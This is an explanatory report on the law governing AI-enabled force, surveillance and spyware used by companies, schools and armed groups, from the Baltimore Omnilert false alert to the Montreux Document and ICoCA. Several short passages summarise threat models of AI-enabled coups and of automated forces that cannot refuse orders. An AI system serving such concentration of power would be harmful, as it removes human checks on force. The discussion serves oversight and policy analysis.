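# Governing coercive AI capabilities held by private and non-state actors

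## What is a coercive AI capability, and who holds one outside the armed forces?

Private companies, schools, shops and armed groups can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch and identify people, break into their devices and help use force against them. Much of this happens outside war, where the laws of war do not apply. On 20 October 2025, for example, gun-detection software from Omnilert, a company in Virginia, mistook a bag of Doritos for a firearm outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Four students allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that police officers arrived with guns drawn, ordered them onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, although officials had already cancelled the alert (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*).

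A coercive capability is a means of making people comply or of harming them. It can consist of physical force, digital intrusion, or surveillance that leads to someone's detention or exclusion. It becomes a coercive AI capability when software performs part of the task by recognising, predicting or deciding. The definition depends on the effect on people, so it includes Omnilert's cameras, which cannot use physical force but can send an alert that brings armed officers to a child.

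School drones are a plain example of physical force. Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes a drone system called Campus Guardian Angel for use against school shooters. Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) reports that the drones weigh about two pounds, fly into an attacker or spray pepper gel, and had not been used during a real attack as of May 2026. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that they reach 50 miles per hour in school corridors. By July, at least nine American schools were getting them, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). Pepper gel is a less-lethal weapon, meaning it should incapacitate without killing, but it still falls within the definition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wants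 rules on police robots and drones to treat pepper spray, tasers and deliberate collisions as bodily harm alongside deadly force.

Spyware, software that secretly takes data from someone's device or takes control of it, is the standard case of digital intrusion. Some spyware reads messages on the phone before the phone encrypts them, which defeats the protection that messaging apps offer. The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees a code of conduct for private security companies. Its policy brief *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* cites the use of the spyware Pegasus against journalists and activists. The brief also describes surveillance that leads to detention. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, hires private companies to fly drones over the Mediterranean and shares the footage with the Libyan Coast Guard. The coast guard forcibly returns migrants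 to Libya, where they face detention and abuse.

AI plays little or no part in these three examples. Mithril says AI does not operate its drones, and spyware can read a phone without AI. In ICoCA's account of the Mediterranean flights, contractors fly the drones and a coast guard acts on the pictures. Private coercion is older than AI, and in each case it matters how much of the work software has taken over.

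### Remote control, AI assistance and autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the machine and decides what it does. Pilots in Austin fly the school drones this way, using three-dimensional maps that the company has made of each building. They can talk to an armed pupil over a two-way radio, and they choose whether to ram or spray. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that the company aims to reach an attacker at Deltona High School in Florida within 15 seconds. Bill King, chief executive of the company selling the drones, says people find it reassuring that no AI is flying. If a pilot injures the wrong pupil, a court would face the fairly familiar questions of whether the pilot had good grounds to use that much force and whether the employer is liable.

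In AI assistance, software detects, ranks or recommends, and a person decides. Omnilert's program searches footage from existing cameras for objects that look like guns, and does not identify faces. When an alert passes a set threshold, the company's monitoring staff review it and send it to school security, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. The legal question then shifts from the force itself to people's reliance on the software. The answer depends on what each person knew about the software's errors, what they had a duty to check, and whether they could reasonably act on an alert.

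An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Nobody chooses the particular victim, so an inquiry has to examine the people who designed the weapon, sold it and switched it on. Reports of such weapons come mainly from wars fought by states. Volker Turk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in June 2026 that the lethal autonomous weapons described in earlier warnings had become a reality, according to Space War's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'*. In September he condemned Russia's reported use of autonomous drones, according to Reuters' *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).

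A machine can also move autonomously without being an autonomous weapon. Some security companies use patrol robots that navigate by themselves and send video and thermal images to a control hub, where AI software looks for threats. As long as a person decides whom to stop, the robot counts as AI assistance.

AI systems that are not fully autonomous also warrant concern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI can change power relations among people without acting independently, including when it does exactly what its operators intend.

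### Holders for, under and against the state

Outside the armed forces, holders differ most in their relation to the state, because that relation largely settles which law reaches them.

Some private holders of coercive AI capabilities act for the state, namely security contractors, firms that supply the police, and spyware sellers with government customers. JURIST's *UN experts warn of growing use of 'proxy actors'* (2025) reports a warning from the UN Working Group on the use of mercenaries, a panel of independent experts, that private military and security companies increasingly serve as proxies in war and peacetime, including by operating drones, as contractors have done in Haiti. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, told the same panel that states should stop relying on private firms for digital operations. Its *Submission to the UN Working Group on the Use of Mercenaries*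 (2026) blames the spread of commercial spyware on the privatisation of state security without effective accountability. The central legal issue for these holders is attribution, which concerns when a private actor's conduct counts as the state's own.

Other private actors use these capabilities for their own purposes, under the state's law. They include shops that use cameras to keep out suspected thieves, employers who monitor staff, and technology companies, whose position is unusual. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points out that states keep formidable powers to coerce and regulate, while a few private companies decide what advanced AI gets built, with which safeguards, and when it is released. The state's main obligation in these cases is its duty to protect, which requires it to prevent, investigate and punish abuses by private actors.

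Armed groups and criminals act against the state. Criminals already rent intrusion tools from one another, a trade known as ransomware as a service, which ICoCA says accounts for 20% of cybercrime. In a request for evidence reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Call for inputs* (2026), the Working Group states that mercenaries and related actors increasingly train both state forces and non-state armed groups to use drones.

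The same company can fall under more than one heading, so it is safer to classify acts than firms. ICoCA mentions retailers that fund biometric police operations, which means that retailers' money supports the state's use of its power to arrest. Omnilert is a private business, but its customer in Baltimore County was a public school system, so its role there was closer to that of a police supplier than that of a company selling cameras to shops.

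It is hard to say how common this is. In 2024 every ICoCA member company advertised at least one service based on information technology, up from 68.5% two years earlier, but that category is wide enough to include ordinary video monitoring. ICoCA also cites a 2023 survey of 1,775 heads of corporate security, in which 42% planned to use AI-powered systems over the following five years, 29% to make more use of security robots and 24% to make more use of drones. The survey covers only plans, and Allied Universal, which ran it, is a large company that sells security services.

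### What AI changes about private force

The most immediate change is that monitoring takes fewer people. Baltimore County connected Omnilert's software to more than 7,000 cameras and had it in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. No school district could pay people to watch 7,000 screens all day. A small staff now looks only at what the software flags, so the number of children monitored no longer depends on the number of staff.

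Remote control lets a pilot in Texas confront someone in Florida, but each drone still occupies a pilot while it flies. An autonomous weapon would remove that limit, since one person could launch many and leave each to find its own target. Force on that scale once needed an organisation with recruits, pay and discipline, which the police could infiltrate or buy off. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an extreme hypothetical in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a next-generation AI system. A coup by this small group would need no one else, whereas a traditional coup needs numerous conspirators. Nothing like this has happened.

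AI may also replace guards who might refuse an order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes this argument about governments. Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so a government that harms that population too badly risks having them overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both checks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the extreme case of a dictator whose army and police force consist of drones and robots that follow orders with total loyalty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the design question of whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons can leave any room for human disobedience.

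These works are about states, and their point is weaker for private force but still holds. A store detective who comes to believe a customer is innocent can let the customer go. A contractor can walk off the job, and either can testify later. Even remote work may weaken this restraint. Security companies told ICoCA that watching from a distance can reduce empathy and moral accountability.

Human guards commit abuses, which ICoCA links partly to poor working conditions and which body cameras help to prevent. Removing a guard therefore removes a possible abuser as well as a possible objector. The power to refuse may also move to the company that supplies the AI. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) observes that rulers both need and fear their security forces, and that AI adds to the state's capacity while making the ruler dependent on the companies that provide it. A vendor that can switch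 off its service can refuse much as a guard could, though probably more often for commercial reasons than for reasons of conscience. This question mostly concerns the future, since both school systems described above still involve people in every decision.

The people around an AI system can be part of the difficulty, because AI products spread a decision among developer, vendor, operator and client. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution* (2025) recounts how this went wrong in Baltimore County. Omnilert's software raised an alert, which the school district's security department reviewed and cancelled after finding no weapon. The principal, Kate Smith, did not know about the cancellation and asked the police officer stationed at the school to intervene, and that officer called for local police. School officials said at the time that the system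 was working as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner. They had a point in the narrow sense that a human reviewer caught the software's mistake. Keeping a human in the loop is a common prescription for AI systems, but here several people were involved and armed officers still came, because the correction never reached the principal.

The students' lawsuit has to challenge the police, school officials and Omnilert separately. According to *Omnilert Litigation*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, the suit claims that the police stopped and searched the teenagers unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures for false alerts, and that Omnilert was negligent. The complaint, quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, alleges that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against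 false Alerts". No court has yet ruled on these claims, and the district maintains that an investigation by the state's education inspector general supported its account.

Supply chains in the wider industry usually have more than four links. The Working Group describes chains of contractors, integrators, resellers, subcontractors and freelance developers, in which a victim may not be able to find out who built the tool or who ordered its use. In response, Chesterman proposes a minimum transparency rule, under which anyone could trace what an AI system does back to a person, a company or a state.

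### The state's claim and the levers of oversight

The sociologist Max Weber described the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Under this monopoly, people may still defend themselves and companies may employ armed guards, but the state decides who may use force and on what terms, and punishes those who go beyond them. The UN Human Rights Council relied on a version of this idea in a draft resolution on mercenaries, in which it expressed concern about security "both as a public good and as a State function" as private companies take on more of it.

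Texas shows how a legislature can delegate part of the state's monopoly on force and then change the terms. State law requires schools to have armed guards. House Bill 462, which DroneLife described while it was pending, proposed letting schools use drone systems such as Campus Guardian Angel instead. Under such a law, schools would still have to provide armed protection, but a company's remote pilots could replace a guard in the building.

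Governments, buyers and victims have six main levers for holding private force to its terms.

| Lever | What it does | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A government allows a company to do a kind of work only on set terms, and can withdraw permission | Before the work starts |
| Contract condition | A buyer writes limits on use, audits or a right to cancel into the purchase | Before and during use |
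| Export control | A government requires its permission before certain goods, software or services leave the country | Before delivery |
| Sanction | A government freezes the assets of a company or person, or forbids others to deal with them | Usually after misconduct comes to light |
| Lawsuit | An injured person asks a court for compensation, or for an order to stop | Usually after the harm |
| Prosecution | The state charges a person or company with a crime | After the offence |

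Governance tools do not work equally well on every holder. Licences and contract conditions suit contractors, shops and vendors, who want to stay in business. Armed groups don't apply for licences, so governments can reach them mainly through their suppliers, using export controls and sanctions, or by catching and prosecuting their members. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes a related tension: if few organisations have powerful AI, they may gain disproportionate authority, and if many have it, nobody may be able to monitor them all.

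The Baltimore County students want damages and a court order to keep the county and its schools from using Omnilert or anything comparable until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff. A buyer can ask for all three in the purchase contract, before the first camera goes live.

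## Which law governs AI-enabled force when there is no war?

Outside war, anyone who uses force is subject first to the ordinary law of the country where it happens. Criminal law punishes assault and killing, with exceptions such as self-defence, and injured people can sue, as the Baltimore County students have done. Human rights law adds duties, but only for states. The laws of war apply once violence amounts to an armed conflict. Unlike peacetime law, they let fighters kill opponents who threaten nobody at that moment.

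### When violence becomes an armed conflict

The usual test for whether an armed conflict exists comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. In *The Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1995), its appeal judges held that an armed conflict exists whenever states use armed force against each other. Within a single country, an armed conflict requires "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Trial judges turned this into two requirements, the intensity of the fighting and the organisation of the parties. Banditry, short-lived uprisings and isolated terrorist attacks do not qualify.

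Judges assess intensity by considering how often and how widely the parties clash, what weapons they use, how many people flee, and whether the government sends in its army. An organised group normally has commanders, supplies, some discipline and the ability to negotiate as one body, though no single one of these is essential.

The threshold for an armed conflict can be fairly low. The ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski and Johan Tarčulovski* (2008) concerned Macedonia in 2001, where the ethnic Albanian National Liberation Army was fighting the police and the army. The group had 2,000 to 2,500 fighters and had not finished building its command structure. The highest estimate of deaths in the clashes that year was 168. The judges still found an armed conflict, partly because about 134,000 people had fled their homes. They also noted that a Belgian military court had found no armed conflict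 in Somalia in 1993 because it considered the groups there anarchic and without responsible command.

Lawyers disagree about whether the gang violence in Haiti is an armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Haiti's Gang Violence and the Armed Conflict Threshold* (2026) explains why War Watch, a project of the Geneva Academy, found an armed conflict between the government and Viv Ansanm, a coalition of gangs. Viv Ansanm controls an estimated 85 to 90% of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and War Watch cites its sub-commanders, training and pooled finances as evidence that it is organised. A UN Human Rights Council report and a Human Rights Watch report, both from March 2026, instead applied human rights law to the security forces' operations. Few people deny that the violence is intense, so the dispute is mainly about whether the gangs are organised enough. War Watch could not reach the same finding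 for Gran Grif, a gang that holds territory in the Artibonite region. If War Watch is right, a contractor could fly the same drone under the laws of war in the capital and under the law-enforcement standard in Artibonite.

A government cannot settle which law applies by announcing that it is at war, because the test is factual. In 2025 the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Volker Turk, the UN human rights chief, still said that American airstrikes on alleged drug boats violated human rights law. The strikes had reportedly killed more than 60 people by then, according to UN News' *US strikes in Caribbean and Pacific breach international law* (2025).

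During a war, the laws of war apply beyond the battlefield. *Armed conflict*, a collection of rulings kept by the IRMCT, the ICTY's successor, includes a 2017 appeal judgment that applied them to crimes in places with no active combat. These laws cover only acts closely connected to the conflict, so a supermarket in a country at war that uses facial recognition against shoplifters remains under ordinary law.

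AI could make the organisation requirement harder to apply. The tribunal's factors describe groups of people, with ranks, recruits and uniforms. Five people with several hundred autonomous weapons might do as much damage as a brigade without having any of these. A court might still find them organised enough "to confront each other with military means", wording that the *Boškoski* judges took from an earlier case. If the court did not, the police would have to treat them as criminals under the law-enforcement standard, however destructive their attack.

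### One drone strike under two bodies of law

Suppose a city's police hire a security company to fly small drones carrying explosives. Software flags a man on a motorbike as a gang member. A pilot follows him as he rides home with no visible weapon, then drops an explosive that kills him and a passer-by. This is AI assistance because the pilot decides to kill.

If the gang and the government are parties to an armed conflict, the strike may be lawful, but the crew must have good grounds to believe that the man is one of the gang's fighters or is directly taking part in hostilities. Someone who only keeps the gang's accounts would normally count as a civilian. If he is a fighter, the crew may attack without warning him or trying to arrest him, even though he threatens nobody on the ride home. The strike can still be lawful despite the passer-by's death if the crew took feasible precautions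 and the civilian harm it expected was not excessive compared with the military advantage. The Lieber Institute points out that even children whom a gang has forced to fight become lawful targets while they take a direct part in the fighting.

A security company needs permission under national law to fight in an internal conflict, because the laws of war do not grant it. Serious violations of the laws of war can be war crimes, although the International Criminal Court currently has no jurisdiction over Haiti, which has signed but not ratified the court's statute.

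Without an armed conflict, the strike is almost certainly unlawful. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) require police to try non-violent means first where they can. Police may use firearms only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few comparably grave situations, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Teaching material from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the example of a suspect about to shoot a hostage or detonate a bomb, whereas a man riding home poses no such threat.

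The crew in the example would breach other rules too. Police should normally identify themselves and give a clear warning before they fire. Afterwards they must get medical help to the injured, notify relatives and report what happened. The victim's family must have access to an independent process. Commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known about unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it. Political instability or a public emergency does not excuse departures from the principles. On this basis Turk told the Human Rights Council in 2025 that most of Haiti's drone strikes were probably unlawful, as Farge reported for Reuters.

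Better identification software would also do more to make killing lawful in war than in peacetime. In war, a correct finding that the man is a fighter goes a long way towards justifying the strike. In peacetime, even a perfect identification would not be enough, because belonging to a gang is not an imminent threat to anyone's life. Police could use the finding to investigate him or, with enough other evidence, to arrest him.

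The law-enforcement standard can allow some remote force. The pilots of the school drones, for example, can give a warning by radio and use pepper gel instead of bullets. Even for less-lethal weapons, the Basic Principles call for careful evaluation of the risk to bystanders, and there may be many in a school corridor.

The Basic Principles are not a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls them soft law, but notes that human rights bodies have widely used them to decide whether force was arbitrary. According to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, lawyers widely regard many of the principles' key rules as binding. For private force, their scope is a bigger difficulty than their legal status, because they address "law enforcement officials", defined as officers of the law with police powers, especially powers of arrest or detention.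 A company's drone pilot who has none of these powers does not clearly fit.

### Why human rights law binds states and not companies

Governments wrote human rights treaties to restrain themselves and left violence between private people mostly to national law. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, confirmed in 2004 that the Covenant binds only its state parties. Companies cannot join the Covenant, and victims cannot file complaints against them with the Committee.

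Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should respect human rights. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026) recommends that governments use the Principles as the main reference for companies that supply military AI. But the Principles are not binding, so a supplier that ignores them faces a legal penalty only if a separate law imposes one.

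Human rights law can still apply to private force indirectly, through claims against the state based on attribution or the duty to protect.

### Attribution: when a company's act is the state's own

The rules for attributing conduct to a state appear in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Police officers are organs of the state, so their acts are the state's acts. A private contractor's acts count as the state's only if one of two further rules applies.

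Article 5 covers people and companies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security company that runs a prison. A victim has to identify the law that gave the company its power, and show that the power was governmental and that the company was using it when it committed the abuse. Arrest and detention clearly count as governmental powers, while guarding a school gate is more doubtful. The victim does not also have to show that officials approved the abuse. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if the company exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions.

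Article 8 covers people who in fact act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The victim doesn't have to point to a law or formal appointment, but must have evidence of the state's role in the particular operation. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contra rebels merely because it had financed, trained and equipped them. To be responsible, it would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened. In the 1999 Tadić judgment, the appeal judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007.

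Haiti shows how hard the evidence can be to get. Jurist's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the government signed a contract with Vectus, an American security company, for drones and "experienced fighters". The contract supports a claim under Article 8, although a victim would still have to connect officials to a particular strike. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police told the New York Times, in an article carried by The San Juan Daily Star, that the government's drone task force had "no legal authorities". If they are right, Article 5 looks less promising. Amnesty International's *Haiti* was still urging the authorities to clarify who was operating the drones and under what legal framework, and a family that does not know who flew the drone will struggle to use either article.

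A software company that sells the police a program for ranking suspects does not usually make arrests, and the state does not usually direct how the company trains the program. If an officer relies on a bad recommendation from the program and shoots someone, the shooting is the state's act, while the supplier's error normally falls under negligence or product-liability law.

### The duty to protect

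The duty to protect applies even when no official took part in the abuse. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a private act can make a state responsible if the state did not take reasonable care to prevent the violation or respond to it. The state is responsible for its own failure, so the victim does not have to prove that the state controlled the attacker.

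The victim must prove that the state should have acted. The European Court of Human Rights set the usual test for attacks on individuals in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998). It requires that the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. This test fits a case in which police ignored a stalker much better than one in which a security robot might injure any of thousands of shoppers.

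For AI products, the duty to regulate may be more useful. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), which concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, the same court required states to have laws and supervision suited to dangerous activities. A government that lets companies fly armed drones without licensing or inspection is arguably in breach of this duty before anyone is hurt, though normally only someone affected could sue. The state must also investigate suspicious deaths, and its failure to do so is often easier to prove than its advance knowledge of a threat.

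The UN Human Rights Committee went further in its 2018 comment on the right to life, saying that a state must ensure that private actors it authorises to use potentially lethal force comply with that right, and that the state remains responsible if they do not. This would help with a law like Texas's House Bill 462 on school drones.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the same right to argue that states must regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about the probability. The argument relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay in preventing serious harm. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact scope. The case for regulating private armed drones does not depend on this principle, because governments already know that explosives are lethal.

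### Why the mercenary rules catch almost nobody

The word "mercenary" comes up often in debates about security companies, but the main treaty definition is extremely narrow. It appears in Article 47 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which applies to wars between states and to certain wars of national liberation. A mercenary must:

- have been recruited specially to fight in an armed conflict;
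- actually take a direct part in the hostilities;
- be motivated essentially by private gain, with a promise of pay substantially above that of comparable soldiers;
- be neither a national of a party to the conflict nor a resident of territory that a party controls;
- not belong to the armed forces of a party;
- not be there on official duty as a soldier of another state.

A person is a mercenary under Article 47 only if they meet all six of its conditions. A government can keep its foreign fighters outside the definition by enlisting them or giving them citizenship. A foreign technician who maintains targeting software or trains soldiers to fly drones may never take a direct part in the fighting, as the definition requires. The required motive is hard to prove. A contractor who kills for a government outside war is also excluded, because the definition covers only people recruited to fight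 in an armed conflict. Even a person who meets all six conditions only loses the right to combatant or prisoner-of-war status. Article 47 does not itself make being a mercenary a crime.

A separate UN convention of 1989 does create crimes, and outside armed conflict it covers people recruited for violence meant to overthrow a government or to undermine a state's constitutional order or territory. It would not normally cover a company that a government hires to fight gangs. Only a few dozen states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Governments have put more effort into other instruments for security companies, such as the Montreux Document, which restates existing law for companies working in armed conflict.

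### Gaps in the rules for autonomous weapons and AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. On 21 November 2026 its 128 member states asked a group of experts to draw up an international instrument during 2027 and 2028. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a diplomat from a country in favour of new law who called the result "disappointing but could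 have been much worse".

Even a binding instrument might not cover police forces or security companies in peacetime. Under a 2001 amendment, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons covers armed conflicts within a country but not riots or sporadic violence. States can give a new protocol a wider scope, but the Geneva talks have concentrated on the laws of war. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), many governments therefore welcomed informal UN consultations in New York in May 2025, where they could discuss law enforcement and the spread of autonomous weapons to non-state actors.

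In Geneva, China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion. Most states wanted to remove it, partly because they feared a loophole for systems that injure people without killing them. The dispute also matters for private security, because companies may well find such systems easier to buy and to justify than lethal ones. Bruun and colleagues report wide support for a compromise, suggested by the ICRC, under which the description would not exclude weapons merely because they have no lethal effect.

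Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons would violate human rights law, which applies in peace as well as war, and expects them to be used in policing. *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary by the report's co-publisher, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, lists the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy among those at stake. The Basic Principles help explain the concern about the right to life, because a machine would have to judge on its own that a threat was imminent, that lesser means would not work and that killing was strictly unavoidable. Recognising a gun would not be enough, because the person holding it might be a hostage who had just taken it from the attacker.

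This part of the argument depends on what machines can do, so it could weaken if they one day judge some threats more reliably than a frightened police officer. Accountability is a separate problem. The Basic Principles hold commanders responsible for unlawful force by the officials under them and protect officials who refuse orders to use it. Both rules assume that a person decides whether to fire.

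Russia and some other states reply that existing law is enough. Jurist reports that Russia made this point about the laws of war, so it does not address policing. A more relevant argument would be that human rights law already forbids arbitrary killing by any means, so police cannot legally use a weapon that fails the law-enforcement standard. The Human Rights Committee came close to this in 2018, when it said that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or peace, unless they have established that their use conforms with the right to life. This argument is good for state forces but much weaker for security companies, which the Covenant does not bind, and victims usually bring claims only after the harm. A specific rule could ban private companies from buying such weapons in the first place.

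The European Union's AI Act leaves another gap. The Act, in force since August 2024, bans some AI systems and restricts others, including police facial recognition. Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation carries out the activity. The exclusion therefore covers surveillance software that a contractor runs solely for a defence ministry. Because the exclusion requires an exclusive purpose, the Act would apply if the contractor later used the same software to help the police at a football match.

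The line between national security and ordinary policing is less clear, for example when a government treats a protest movement as a security threat. Privacy International argues that states should not use "defence" or "national security" as blanket reasons to avoid regulation. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Druzin and colleagues describe as the first binding international treaty on AI risks, excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

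The table sorts these rules by holder.

| Holder | Applicable law | Enforcer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security company or supplier working for a state | National law; human rights law for acts attributable to the state | National courts and prosecutors; human rights courts and committees, against the state | Victims may lack evidence of legal authority or state control |
| Shop, employer or technology company acting for itself | National law, which the state's duty to protect requires to be adequate | Regulators, national courts and prosecutors | Victims have no direct claim against the company under human rights treaties |
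| Gang or other group outside armed conflict | National criminal law; the law-enforcement standard limits the police response | Police and prosecutors | Enforcement is weak where the group controls territory |
| Organised armed group in an armed conflict | Laws of war and national criminal law | National courts, and international courts with jurisdiction | An international court may have no jurisdiction |

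## Do the rules for private military and security companies cover drones and AI?

On 16 September 2007, armed employees of Blackwater, an American security company, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square, Baghdad. According to White's *The Privatisation of Military and Security Functions and Human Rights*, the killings exposed how little anyone could do to hold contractors to account, and contributed to parallel efforts to write common rules for the industry. The drafters had convoys, checkpoints and rifles in mind, but the rules define security companies by the services they sell, so they can also cover a company that flies drones or runs facial recognition. However, companies can choose whether to sign up to the rules, and those that do get little guidance on what to do differently when software makes part of a decision.

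### The Montreux Document and the Code of Conduct

The Montreux Document (2008) is an understanding among states. Switzerland and the ICRC led the talks, 17 states took part, and about 60 now support the document. It is not a treaty and creates no new duties. One part restates what international law requires of the state that hires a security company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. The other part lists 73 good practices, such as licensing companies, vetting their staff and deciding which services to keep in government hands.

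The Montreux Document's list of military and security services includes operating weapons systems. An armed drone is a weapons system whether a pilot or a program steers it, so a government that hires drone pilots instead of guards is still within the Document's scope. Under its good practices, before outsourcing a service, governments should consider whether it could draw contractors into direct participation in hostilities. A contractor who picks targets for a drone clearly runs that risk. An engineer who maintains the program that suggests the targets may run it too, though lawyers would disagree about that case. The list does not mention surveillance, and nobody inspects states to see whether they follow the good practices.

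Companies that join the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers (2010) accept rules on force, detention, training and the treatment of people they come into contact with. The Code's limits on firearms closely resemble those in the UN's Basic Principles for police, but they also bind staff without police powers, whom the Principles do not clearly cover. When a state formally authorises a company to help with law enforcement, the company's staff must at least meet the Principles. Article 23, as ICoCA points out, also forbids companies to depart from the Code because of a contract, a superior's orders or a public emergency. A member that flew armed drones for a government fighting gangs would have to hold its pilots to these limits even if the client wanted something else.

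### What membership involves

Fifty-eight companies signed the Code in November 2010, and more than 700 had signed by 2013, none of them needing to pass an inspection to do so. ICoCA, founded in 2013 to put the Code into practice, requires more than a signature, and most of the original signatories never joined. It had 92 member and affiliate companies in 2022 and 154 in September 2024. Of those 154, 64 were certified by ICoCA, and the other 90 had committed to the Code without being certified.

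Governments, companies and civil society groups have equal numbers of seats on ICoCA's board. To become certified, a company normally first pays an independent auditor to assess it against an industry standard, such as PSC.1, an American standard from 2012 that the US Department of Defense supported, or ISO 18788, an international standard from 2015. Both are management standards, so the auditor looks at whether the company has assessed its risks, trained its staff, set rules on force and arranged to handle incidents and complaints, and whether it follows its own procedures. ICoCA then asks for further information about human rights. This process can reveal that a company has no policy on facial recognition, but it is not designed to test whether the company's facial recognition makes too many mistakes.

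After certification, ICoCA monitors companies through their self-assessments, public reports and field visits. People who say a member company has harmed them can complain to ICoCA, which may direct them to the company's own grievance procedure or offer mediation. ICoCA can suspend or expel a company but cannot order it to pay compensation.

Clients give companies much of their reason to join ICoCA. The US State Department has required companies that bid to protect its diplomats to be ICoCA members, and the Department of Defense requires its private security contractors abroad to comply with PSC.1 or ISO 18788. Since 2015, Swiss law has required companies based in Switzerland to adhere to the Code if they sell security services abroad. These conditions work well for guarding contracts. But a police force or border agency that buys camera software may not think of itself as hiring a security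 company, in which case it has no obvious reason to include such a condition.

Some of the most dangerous companies stay outside. According to *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law* (Mosidze, 2025), the Russian company Wagner, which never joined, reportedly took part in 298 violent events in Mali between December 2021 and June 2023. The paper also cites a finding by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research that security companies were involved in 9% of drone incidents from 2018 to 2023, particularly in Africa. That figure covers all drones, with or without AI. Wagner used drones for surveillance, and possibly for attacks, in Mali and the Central African Republic. Russia does not support the Montreux Document, and a company gains nothing from paying for certification if its main client does not care about it.

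There is little direct evidence that certification or monitoring changes how companies behave. Mosidze concludes that the Montreux Document and the Code have had limited impact because they lack effective enforcement and treat companies mostly as recipients of weapons, although some also supply them. This is a legal analysis of the arms trade and does not compare certified with uncertified guards. Such a comparison would be difficult because careful companies are more likely to seek certification. The number of complaints is also a poor measure, because a low number could mean either that companies behave well or that victims have never heard of ICoCA. People filmed or injured by a drone are especially unlikely to know which company was flying it.

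Fifteen years after companies first signed the Code, ICoCA found that the private security sector was still largely unaware of the risks that new technologies pose to human rights and under the laws of war.

### How the Code applies to drones and software

ICoCA reached that finding in a 2024–2025 research project with ICT4Peace, a Geneva think tank. They consulted more than 50 experts, security companies and civil society groups through interviews and workshops, then discussed the recommendations with 20 experts in March 2025. They also found that every member company now advertises some technology-based service. Nearly 70% of certified companies offered surveillance and remote monitoring, and at least 25 members offered cybersecurity in 2024, up from 10 in 2022. Part of that increase may come from newcomers that used the technology before they joined, since membership grew by more than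 60 companies over those two years.

Adoption is uneven. Many guards work in places without reliable electricity or a phone signal, and some clients will not pay extra for technology. A British expert told ICoCA that in countries such as Iraq or Afghanistan "technology can only go so far". So many members still use vehicle trackers or remotely monitored cameras, and expect to buy AI later.

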